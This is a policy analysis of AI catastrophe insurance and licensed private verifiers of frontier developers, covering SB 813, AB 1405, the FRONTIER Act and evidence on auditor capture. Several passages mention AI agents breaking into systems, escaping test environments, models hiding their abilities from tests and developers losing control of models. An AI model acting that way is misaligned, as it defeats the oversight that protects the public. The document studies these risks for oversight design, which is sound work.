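An insurer normally relies on its customers suffering losses at different times. Suppose it covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in a year less than once every 500 years on average.

Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and a fault in the model would harm all of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. To survive all but the worst year in 200, it needs about $20 million if failures are independent and $1 billion if they are shared. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting that money at risk, each customer's annual premium would be about $11,600 for independent failures and $90,000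 for shared ones. Signing up more customers who use the same model would not lower the premium, because they would all claim at once.

The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world, showed that ordinary software can also fail this way. Insurers usually pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure insurance companies. But reinsurers work with insurers everywhere, so a fault in a popular AI model could bring them claims from many insurers.

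The problem is different for developers because there are so few of them. An insurer that covered all five leading developers could not spread a $100 billion loss very far. The developers might also suffer losses at the same time, for instance if someone published a way to bypass the safeguards on every company's models. A developer's insurer might also cover hospitals and factories damaged in the same catastrophe, and so have to pay claims on several policies at once.

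### What incident records can show

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits in a 2026 study, *Understanding AI risk*. Reported cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Over five years, cases would multiply by about 3.7 at the lower rate and about 11 at the higher one. An insurer that chose the wrong database could therefore set its premiums at a third of what it needed or three times what it needed.

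Eling warns against treating these numbers as estimates of insured losses. They reflect wider use of AI, changes in what the databases include and greater willingness to report, as well as any change in how dangerous AI is. In one database, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high in systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. That suggests oversight is worth asking about, but it doesn't show that adding oversight would halve the harm, because people may use unsupervised systems for more dangerous jobs.

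He thinks insurers can manage operational errors with clear causes and limited losses, some liability claims and AI-enabled cyberattacks. He is much less optimistic about failures that affect many organisations at once, losses with no clearly responsible party and extreme events with few precedents, all of which could describe an AI catastrophe.

### What insurance regulators could do

In September 2026, CSIS proposed that the government collect data on AI incidents, that state and federal officials examine AI exclusions together, that Congress prepare a public backstop for the largest losses, and that governments license private bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the verification idea, funded the research. CSIS mainly wants American businesses to adopt AI faster. It expects better safety practices to follow, but a policy can speed up adoption without improving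 safety practices.

State commissioners can already approve or refuse exclusions. If they refused more of them, businesses would keep their cover, although some insurers might raise prices or stop selling policies. The effect on frontier developers would be small, because large companies often negotiate their own policies or buy from "surplus lines" insurers, whose wording does not usually need state approval. Forcing insurers to cover AI harm could also make their business customers less careful about which models they use, since an exclusion leaves each company to pay for its own bad choices.

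CSIS proposes a milder step, a working group convened by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify which losses businesses cannot insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London ordered its members to state this for cyber risk from 2019. Clear wording would help customers find gaps in their cover before they had a loss, but it would probably also lead to more exclusions at first, as it did for cyber risk. It would affect a developer's safety plan only if the developer then had to buy explicit cover from an insurer that inspected it.

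**Collecting incident data** has a better chance of improving safety. CSIS proposes a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the US standards agency, modeled on the system pilots and air traffic controllers use to report near misses. NASA has run that system since 1976, and it receives tens of thousands of reports a year, partly because people who report get limited protection from punishment. The proposal would also require companies to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Insurers could use the data to set premiums, and developers could learn from one another's mistakes even without buying insurance. Illinois has gone further for frontier developers, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

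CSIS proposes protecting incident reports from public records requests and from use in lawsuits. This would make companies more willing to share them, but it could conflict with Weil's plan to make developers pay for near misses, since a victim might need the same facts to sue. One solution would be to protect only the report, so that a court could still obtain the developer's underlying records. CSIS also says AI incident reports would give attackers little help. That is true of a report about a chatbot that invents a medical code, but a detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test could be quite useful to attackers, so a few reports would have to stay secret.

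Regulators also set **capital requirements**, the money an insurer must hold in case claims are unusually high. In the example of the shared model, a regulator that assumed independent failures would let the insurer operate with $20 million, and the insurer would go bankrupt when the model failed. Requiring $1 billion would make cover much more expensive, and some customers would go uninsured. But victims would be paid, and the insurer's owners would have a strong reason to check whether the model was safe, because they could lose $1 billion of their own money. Regulators could apply the same rules to captives, so that a developer could not meet an insurance requirement with a captive that had no money.

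**Permitting pools** would make cover easier to buy. If each insurer would risk at most $100 million on one developer, twenty could together offer $2 billion. Competitors that agree on prices can break antitrust law, but US federal law exempts much of the insurance business where states regulate it. A 1986 federal law also lets companies in similar businesses form an insurer for their own liability, which AI developers could use to form a mutual. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* expects explicit AI policies with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates, but says catastrophes will need special arrangements such as a mutual or government support. A pool would improve safety only if it inspected developers and refused to cover the worst ones, because otherwise it would spread losses from the same risks among more companies.

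### How a public backstop could weaken care

Governments have often stepped in when insurers would not cover very large losses. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Under the Act, insurers pay the first part of the losses from a certified attack, and the government pays most of the rest up to a limit. Insurers pay no premium for this protection, but the government can later recover some of what it pays through a charge on policyholders. Britain created Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer with government support, after IRA bombs in London in 1992 and 1993.

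A similar backstop for AI would let insurers sell larger policies without risking bankruptcy, and victims would be more likely to receive compensation. But it could also pay for harm that a developer should have prevented. Consider again the $10 billion incident with a 10% chance of happening each year, and the $300 million measure that halves the chance. Suppose that premiums fully reflect the risk and that there are five developers:

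| Arrangement | Share of the loss borne by the developer and its insurer | Developer's yearly saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $10 billion | $500 million |
| The government pays 80% of losses above $2 billion, free of charge | $3.6 billion | $180 million |
| The insurer pays $500 million and the five developers split the rest equally | $2.4 billion | $120 million |
| The government pays as in the second row, but charges a fee that reflects the risk | $3.6 billion, plus the fee | $500 million |

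The developer would buy the measure if there were no government backstop, but not if the backstop were free. Charging a fee for the backstop would restore the incentive, because the measure would cut the fee by $320 million and the premium by $180 million. But the government would then have to estimate the risk itself, which insurance was supposed to do for it.

CSIS acknowledges this danger, citing evidence that terrorism insurance has encouraged carelessness. It prefers a layered system like the one for nuclear power. Private insurers might cover the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only above that. This protects taxpayers better than the terrorism programme does, because companies pay first. But as the third row shows, it could leave the responsible developer with even less reason to be careful, because the other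 four developers would get the remaining $380 million of the yearly saving. Charging riskier developers more and making the responsible one pay first, as Friedman suggests for the same problem, would help here too.

The point at which government money becomes available also matters. If it covered losses above $30 billion and a developer with over $130 billion caused a $100 billion disaster, taxpayers could pay $70 billion that the developer could have paid. A backstop that began only after the developer had run out of money would avoid this. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, such a backstop would help survivors without greatly reducing the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe, but it would not make the catastrophe any less likely.

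CSIS would delay the backstop until incident data showed what it needed to cover, and would define in advance what counts as a catastrophic AI failure and who decides. Without that definition, the parties might spend years in court arguing over whether a failure qualified. The drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack, and did not settle until January 2024. An AI failure that damaged thousands of companies in different ways would be harder to define than an accident at a known nuclear reactor.

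China is using government support for insurance to speed up AI adoption. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines that made AI a priority for specialised insurance and called for a national system of risk reserves. American businesses may want similar cover, but subsidised insurance hides the cost of risky AI from the companies that develop and use it. If the United States provided a backstop, it could require outside inspections, incident reports and fees that rose with risk in return. Those conditions would do more for safety than the money would, and the government could impose most of them without a backstop.

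## How do licensed private regulators work, and which laws provide for them?

Without relying on insurers, a government could license private bodies to judge AI developers' safety plans and require each developer to hire one. Supporters hope this would combine the authority of a government regulator with the expertise of private specialists. California passed two laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI systems, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go much further.

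### Regulatory markets

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, proposed licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their proposal, the government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and each develops its own way of achieving that outcome. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from one of them and follow its requirements. The government checks whether the regulators are meeting its goals and revokes the licences of those that fail.

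The government would require the same level of safety from all private regulators, but each could use whatever methods worked best. One might install monitoring hardware, while another might rely on risk-assessment software or a system for handling complaints. They would compete on things like price and how little they disrupted their customers' work.

Suppose the government required every developer to cut the annual chance of the $10 billion incident discussed earlier from 10% to 5%. One private regulator might require the $300 million measure that achieves this. A second could win the first one's customers by finding a way to do the same for $200 million, and the government would not have to know in advance that the cheaper way existed. But a third might require only a $50 million filter that cut the chance to 9%. Developers would have a financial reason to choose the third regulator, so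 the system would work only if the government noticed the failure and revoked that regulator's licence.

The government could take years to notice that the third regulator was missing the target. If that regulator oversaw five developers for four years, there would be a 15% chance of no incident. A regulator that met the target would still have a 64% chance of at least one incident while overseeing the same developers for the same period. The government could therefore easily punish the better regulator and spare the worse one. For a catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.1%, it could learn almost nothing from the record of past disasters.

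The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by evidence that arrives sooner, such as break-ins by AI agents, or repeat some of their tests itself. For either, it would need officials who understand AI, but probably fewer than if it inspected every developer itself. The government could also set intermediate goals, such as that no agent may leave its test environment. These are easier to check, but a regulator might meet them all and still miss the danger that mattered.

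In a later article, *Regulatory Markets* (2023, since updated), Hadfield and Clark write that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances, but they still want governments to start building them quickly. They argue that private regulators could work in several countries and adapt their services to each government's goals, so governments would not need to agree on a single set of rules. The idea has also attracted some former opponents of regulation. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had long wanted to leave AI regulation to the industry, but in 2024 he called for a regulatory market in AI testing companies.

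### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball's proposal would be voluntary for developers. The government would authorise private bodies to certify that a developer had met a heightened standard of care, and the law would then protect that developer from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, so that they could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance.

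The safeguards Ball has in mind include checking training data for security problems, making models harder to trick and monitoring them for illegal requests. Private bodies could also pass safety information between developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly. The legal protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law, because Ball is mainly concerned with physical harm and loss of property.

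In the pathogen scenario, certification would probably defeat the families' negligence claim, because a user had misused the model. It would not protect a developer whose own agent shut down a hospital's computers. Weil and Arnold oppose this kind of liability shield. Ball replies that the evaluator would require more than the law does now.

How much more it could ask for depends on what the protection is worth. Suppose customers' misuse would cause the $10 billion incident, and the developer is strictly liable. Without certification, the developer would each year spend $300 million on the measure and still expect to pay $500 million in damages. It would therefore accept certification as long as meeting the requirements cost no more than $800 million a year. Under negligence, the protection would be worth less because a careful developer already expects to win most lawsuits.

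The protection is worth least for the largest catastrophes. In the earlier $1 trillion example, the developer expects to pay only $50 million a year. If a private body required the $300 million safeguard, the developer would do better to stay outside the system, unless the protection also covered many smaller claims. Hadfield and Clark's version avoids this problem because developers have to buy oversight from someone.

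A voluntary system might win support from legislators who would vote against compulsory oversight. Private regulators would have to keep their requirements useful to attract customers, and governments could gain some experience of private regulation before deciding whether to require it.

### Fathom's verification organizations

Fathom, the nonprofit that funded CSIS's research on AI insurance, promotes a version it calls the independent verification organization, or IVO. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his proposal. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, says the author and colleagues developed the model a decade ago for complex, fast-moving technologies. It mentions bills, studies and pilots in states from California to Connecticut.

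When Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act, it said it wants a law that sets one public standard and has the government license competing organizations to check whether developers meet it. Those organizations could improve their methods without waiting for new legislation, but the government could revoke a licence if their work was inadequate. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's model. The main difference is that their private regulators would set requirements that companies had to follow, whereas an organization that only verifies could leave enforcement to the government.

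Legislators have used the name IVO for bodies with very different powers. An IVO in California will be an auditor with a government credential, and no developer will have to hire one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to let an IVO examine their confidential records and judge whether their safety plans were good enough.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 was at first much closer to Ball's proposal. An early version would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and certification could have protected developers in civil cases, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission on AI safety standards, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which also lists Fathom as the bill's source. A later version analysed by the California Assembly covered both reviews of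 whether an AI system complied with state law and reviews against an "advanced safety standard", which could have exceeded the law's requirements.

The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 omits the commission, the advanced standard and the liability shield. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating IVOs, after consulting groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. An IVO must show that it can assess the risks from AI systems, has qualified staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. It may charge those companies, but its fee cannot depend on the result.

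SB 813 does not require an AI developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. Some news coverage suggested otherwise, including the headline of the CBS News report, which said the new laws required independent audits.

The law replaces the shield with a rule about evidence. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the defendant had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), an article for businesses, describes the rule's exact meaning as unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

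In the pathogen scenario, a developer could tell the jury that it had passed an audit, and the families could answer that the audit never examined the filter that failed. If the auditor had warned about the filter, the families could use the warning against the developer. Courts already consider industry practice and internal rules when they decide what was reasonable, so the provision may not change much. It is also worth less to a developer than immunity. In the $1 trillion example, an audit that reduced the chance of losing such a lawsuit by a tenth would save the developer $5 million a year, while immunity would save it $50 million.

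### Registration under AB 1405

AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a covered AI audit in California without registering with the state. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. According to CalMatters, the state will charge auditors annual fees and let the public report misconduct by registered auditors.

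Under AB 1405, an auditor's report must describe the scope and limits of its work, the problems it found and how the company could fix them. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, according to Mondaq. That statement could be useful for frontier developers, because SB 53 requires them to follow their own safety plans. An auditor could check, for instance, whether a developer ran every test it had promised to run before releasing a model. But AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those were the right tests, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to commission the audit.

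OpenAI supported both bills, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The alliance worried that California would set its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. Its support for the California bills is weak evidence that it welcomes strict oversight, since neither law requires it to do anything.

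### Newsom's executive order

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom decided they should start sooner and might need to be stronger. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites the break-ins by AI agents and apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons. It brings forward two deadlines:

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria for becoming an IVO | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
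| Set up the registry of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |

Published accounts of the registry's opening date conflict. Xinhua gives the date in the law, while Mondaq gives the order's deadline as May 2027 in one place and December 2027 in another; the order itself says December. The order does not change the 2029 start of the ban on unregistered auditors. Even on the faster timetable, California may have no designated IVOs until well into 2027.

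The order also directed the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026. The governor named the experts on 23 September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They were to consider whether the state should require all large frontier developers to have IVOs on site to carry out periodic audits and evaluations. They were also to consider a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would keep testing, and wider reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of their models. The order does not require the agency to publish its advice, and the legislature would have to change the law before any of these measures became compulsory.

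Another option was to have developers' safety plans and risk assessments "independently verified" against standards that an IVO considered adequate. Verification might only mean confirming that a plan was complete and that its claims were true. Or it might mean deciding whether the plan would keep the risk of catastrophe low enough, which would give the IVO much of the power that Hadfield and Clark had in mind.

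### Two reviews under the FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an annual audit would check whether a developer followed its safety plan, and a separate assessment would judge whether the plan was good enough. California's laws do not separate these two questions.

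The audit would apply to any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer, but it would not need a licence. It would describe any important departures from the plan and assess the company's internal controls.

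The assessment of the plan would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that about five companies meet these thresholds. Each would have to hire an IVO licensed by a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would examine confidential records, question staff and report at least every six months. Its assessment would also cover models the developer used only internally, which a review before each public release could miss.

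Under an earlier draft from June 2026, licensed IVOs would have both audited large developers' compliance and assessed whether their plans were adequate, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. The new division of these jobs makes sense if few people can judge a safety plan. Any competent auditor can find out whether a company ran a promised test, but far fewer can tell whether the test would detect a model that was hiding its abilities.

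To get a licence, an IVO would have to submit a plan setting out its tests, its methods and how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding every part adequate to ensure acceptable safety. This makes the bill closer to ordinary regulation than it first appears. Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to discover good methods because officials don't know them, but officials would have to recognise good methods before granting the first licence. Expert panels could advise the officials, and evaluating a few proposals is still easier than inventing the methods.

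### What counts as an adequate plan?

The FRONTIER Act would require "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". It defines these as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a serious risk of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come about in certain ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

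A plan could meet this standard and still leave out a worthwhile safeguard. In the $1 trillion example, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and the $300 million safeguard would prevent half of it. If the model brought society $5 billion of benefits a year, those benefits would outweigh the risk even without the safeguard. A developer could therefore pass without buying the safeguard, although buying it would leave society $200 million a year better off. Shavell's standard of care would require the safeguard, but the bill requires only that the model's benefits outweigh its risks.

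The standard would be much stricter for the worst risks. By the earlier estimate, a model that created a one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction would cause $80 billion of expected harm a year, so it would need at least that much in yearly benefits. But two honest IVOs could disagree about that probability by a factor of 100, and about the benefits too. An optimistic IVO could approve a plan that a more cautious one would reject, and both could claim to be applying the law.

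The Under Secretary, who would have to set minimum requirements for safety plans and assessments within 180 days of the bill becoming law, could reduce this problem by making them detailed. But more detailed requirements would leave IVOs less freedom to try different methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, sees the ability to draw on specialists' expertise and competition as one of the bill's strengths.

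### When an IVO finds a problem

Suppose an IVO concluded that a developer's test environments would not reliably contain its agents. It would have to send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a draft it disliked. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do, and the IVO another seven to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a version of the report with sensitive details removed.

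Between reports, the IVO would also have to tell the government within seven days if it became convinced that one of its findings was no longer valid, for example because an agent had escaped from a test environment it had approved. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident, or to check an IVO's earlier findings. These assessments could partly make up for the shortage of disasters to learn from, because officials could discover that an IVO was doing poor work without waiting for a catastrophe.

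The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the IVO's advice. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to duties such as hiring an IVO, giving it access and responding to its reports. A company that refused to hire one for a year could owe up to $365 million, far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a violation. But a company that hired an IVO, published the IVO's criticism and changed nothing might pay no fine under the same section. The Under Secretary's rules might close this gap because they must address when corrective action is mandatory, but it is unclear whether that applies to developers or to IVOs.

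Ignoring an IVO would still be legally risky for the company. If a catastrophe followed, the victims' lawyers could show the jury the IVO's signed opinion that the company's safety plan had been inadequate. That would be strong evidence of negligence and might support a claim of recklessness. An IVO that thought a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would also have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

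The bill would protect a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except when deliberate misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organizations might do the work, because a single claim could bankrupt them. But a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence, whereas an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money.

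### Private regulators or auditors?

The proposals and laws differ most in whether developers have to take part and what the reviewer decides:

| Proposal or law | Is review compulsory? | Standard | Who approves the reviewer | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | Outcomes set by government | Government | The developer must follow its regulator's requirements |
| Ball | No | A heightened standard of care | Government | Protection from tort claims over users' misuse |
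| SB 813 | No | Recognised audit standards | California's Government Operations Agency | Courts may consider the audit, but it does not decide the case |
| AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | The same agency registers auditors | Unregistered auditors cannot do the work from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Yes, for large developers | The developer's own safety plan | No licence needed | The developer publishes the findings and faces fines if it has no audit |
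| FRONTIER Act assessment | Yes, for very large developers | Expected benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | The Under Secretary | As above, with possible referral for an emergency order |

Developers would normally pay their reviewers under all of these arrangements, which creates an obvious conflict of interest.

Neither California law creates a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's sense. AB 1405 registers auditors, and SB 813 gives some of them a better credential. A developer could ask a Californian IVO to judge whether its safety plan was adequate, because IVOs are supposed to be able to assess risk under the law. But the developer could also choose a narrower audit or no audit, and SB 813 sets no level of safety that a plan must reach.

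The grounds for revocation also differ. California's agency must consider removing an IVO for conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on its competence. The law does not list approving a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, that would be a reason to revoke the IVO's licence, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a good reason to report problems, but they might also protect themselves by listing every weakness they could think of, which would make their most important warnings harder to notice.

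Of these laws and bills, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to a regulatory market, because its assessment combines a public standard, compulsory review and licences that the government can take away. It is also the only one that clearly requires someone outside the company to judge whether a safety plan is adequate. Its IVOs could recommend changes but not order them, so they would be partly regulators and partly expert witnesses for the government.

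The market might also be too small for much competition. If two IVOs shared five customers and the government revoked one licence, the other would have to serve all five at short notice. Officials might tolerate poor work from an IVO to avoid that. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report each year on how many IVOs there were, whether they had enough capacity and what kept others from entering the market.

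### Federal delay and state law

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Even if the bill passed, the first assessment report could be about two years away. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to hire one, and the first report could come six months later. This timeline assumes that the Under Secretary licensed an IVO as soon as the rules were ready. If no organization qualified, developers would never have to hire an IVO. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes how much the bill asks of an Under Secretary whom it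 creates in a single definition. The same official would write the rules for safety plans, license IVOs and receive incident reports.

The delay matters more because the bill would restrict what states can do in the meantime. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, independent verification or incident reporting. It gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. Generally applicable laws, which should include most negligence law, would remain.

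SB 813 might survive because it imposes no obligations on developers, but California probably could not require them to have IVOs on site, as Newsom's order suggests. One national system would spare developers from satisfying several sets of auditors, and a federal official would have more power over them than most states do. But if Commerce took years to license its first IVO, the largest developers could go without any compulsory assessment of their safety plans, and states could do little about it. Congress could prevent this by letting state verification requirements stand until the first federal assessments were complete.

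## What would stop private regulators from favouring the companies that pay them?

If developers choose and pay their own assessors, the assessors have a reason to be lenient. Weil considers this a basic flaw in proposals that rely on IVOs. If one IVO demands an expensive safeguard, the developer can hire another that does not. He therefore expects competition, which was supposed to improve IVOs, to make them more lenient.

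An example with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation could be. Suppose an IVO is worth $100 million and makes a profit of $5 million a year from each developer. One client wants to skip the $300 million safeguard from the earlier example, which cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the IVO insists on the safeguard, it loses the client. If it lets the client skip the safeguard, it runs an extra 0.05% chance each year that a catastrophe will happen and the government will shut the IVO down. That is an expected loss of $50,000 a year, a hundredth of its profit from the client.

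Some assessors stay honest even though the companies they assess pay them. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their electrical products, for instance. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a safety mark they can trust. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers.

He also argues that a liability shield would make the problem worse, because developers would have a reason to take only the precautions needed to get it. Suppose a developer finds a $20 million measure that would prevent $100 million of expected harm from misuse, but its IVO doesn't require it. A developer liable for the harm would pay for the measure, but a shielded one would not. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 that lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Their certification will give companies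 some help in court, but not a full shield.

### The threat of losing a licence

Supporters of private regulators expect the government to keep the regulators honest. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark argue that the threat of losing a licence would stop regulators from competing to be lenient. The threat is realistic only if developers have other regulators to move to, so the government might limit each regulator's share of the market. In their example of testing for biological weapons risks, a group of experts would decide which regulators' methods were good enough and keep re-examining those methods, perhaps often at first.

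Under Ball's proposal, all of a regulator's clients would also lose their protection from lawsuits if the government revoked its licence. A careful developer would have a reason to avoid a lenient regulator, because another client's accident could end its own protection. Ball also suggests making regulators' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked for developers off regulators' boards, and capping the share of staff who come from the industry. Fathom, which Weil says turned Ball's idea into model legislation, also relies on the government's power to revoke licences.

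Weil replies that the government would need enough expertise to challenge the IVOs' technical judgements and enough independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both would have much less reason to use private regulators. This is a serious objection, though checking a sample of the regulators' work would take fewer experts than doing all of it. Officials might also hesitate to impose Ball's collective penalty. If three of the five leading developers used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball himself calls the penalty a blunt instrument for serious misconduct.

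### Credit ratings and aircraft

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. The downgrades alone do not prove the agencies were biased, since many people with nothing to gain from high ratings also misjudged the housing market.

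*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two studies that provide better evidence. One found that, within a single rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

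In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to collect their fees upfront. This made it harder for a client to withhold payment for a bad rating, but the client could still take its next security to another agency. California's rule that an IVO's fee cannot depend on its findings likewise leaves a client free to switch to another IVO.

In aircraft certification, assessors depend even more heavily on the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after flight-control software responded to faulty sensor readings, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that some of the employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass important safety information to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the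 employees in this role who responded said they perceived potential undue pressure.

An IVO would be more independent than a Boeing employee. Delegation does not always fail, since flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA delegated work to manufacturers. But the FAA could not correct problems that nobody told it about. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this risk by requiring IVOs to send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time.

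### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

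Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to it for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers chose at random |
| Payment | The factory paid about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid 45,000 rupees |
| Checking | Very little | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning |
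| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. Many auditors reported figures just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention. The new system made such false reports 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better firms.

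Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at factories under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest ones discharged less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. This fits how the regulator punished factories. When it acted on pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% when pollution was only slightly over the limit. Factories had little reason to fear an honest report unless it would lead to a severe penalty. An honest IVO might likewise have little effect on a developer that could safely ignore its advice.

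The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 of benefits, but they warn that auditors and the people checking them might begin to collude over time.

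The failure of Gujarat's old system may be as informative for AI as the success of the new one. Under the old system, Gujarat already certified auditors, limited how long they could keep a client and could remove dishonest ones. These safeguards, which are similar to those in many proposals for private AI regulators, did not work when hardly anyone checked the auditors' reports.

### What should assessors earn money for?

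*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare ways for a government to pay private AI regulators. In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests. AI companies see whether it has done so, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster and has to slow down if the regulator catches it.

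Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are safe only if the regulator has good tests. In the main example, good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and poor tests never do. Good tests cost the regulator one unit of profit, and the government offers a payment of 1.2 units.

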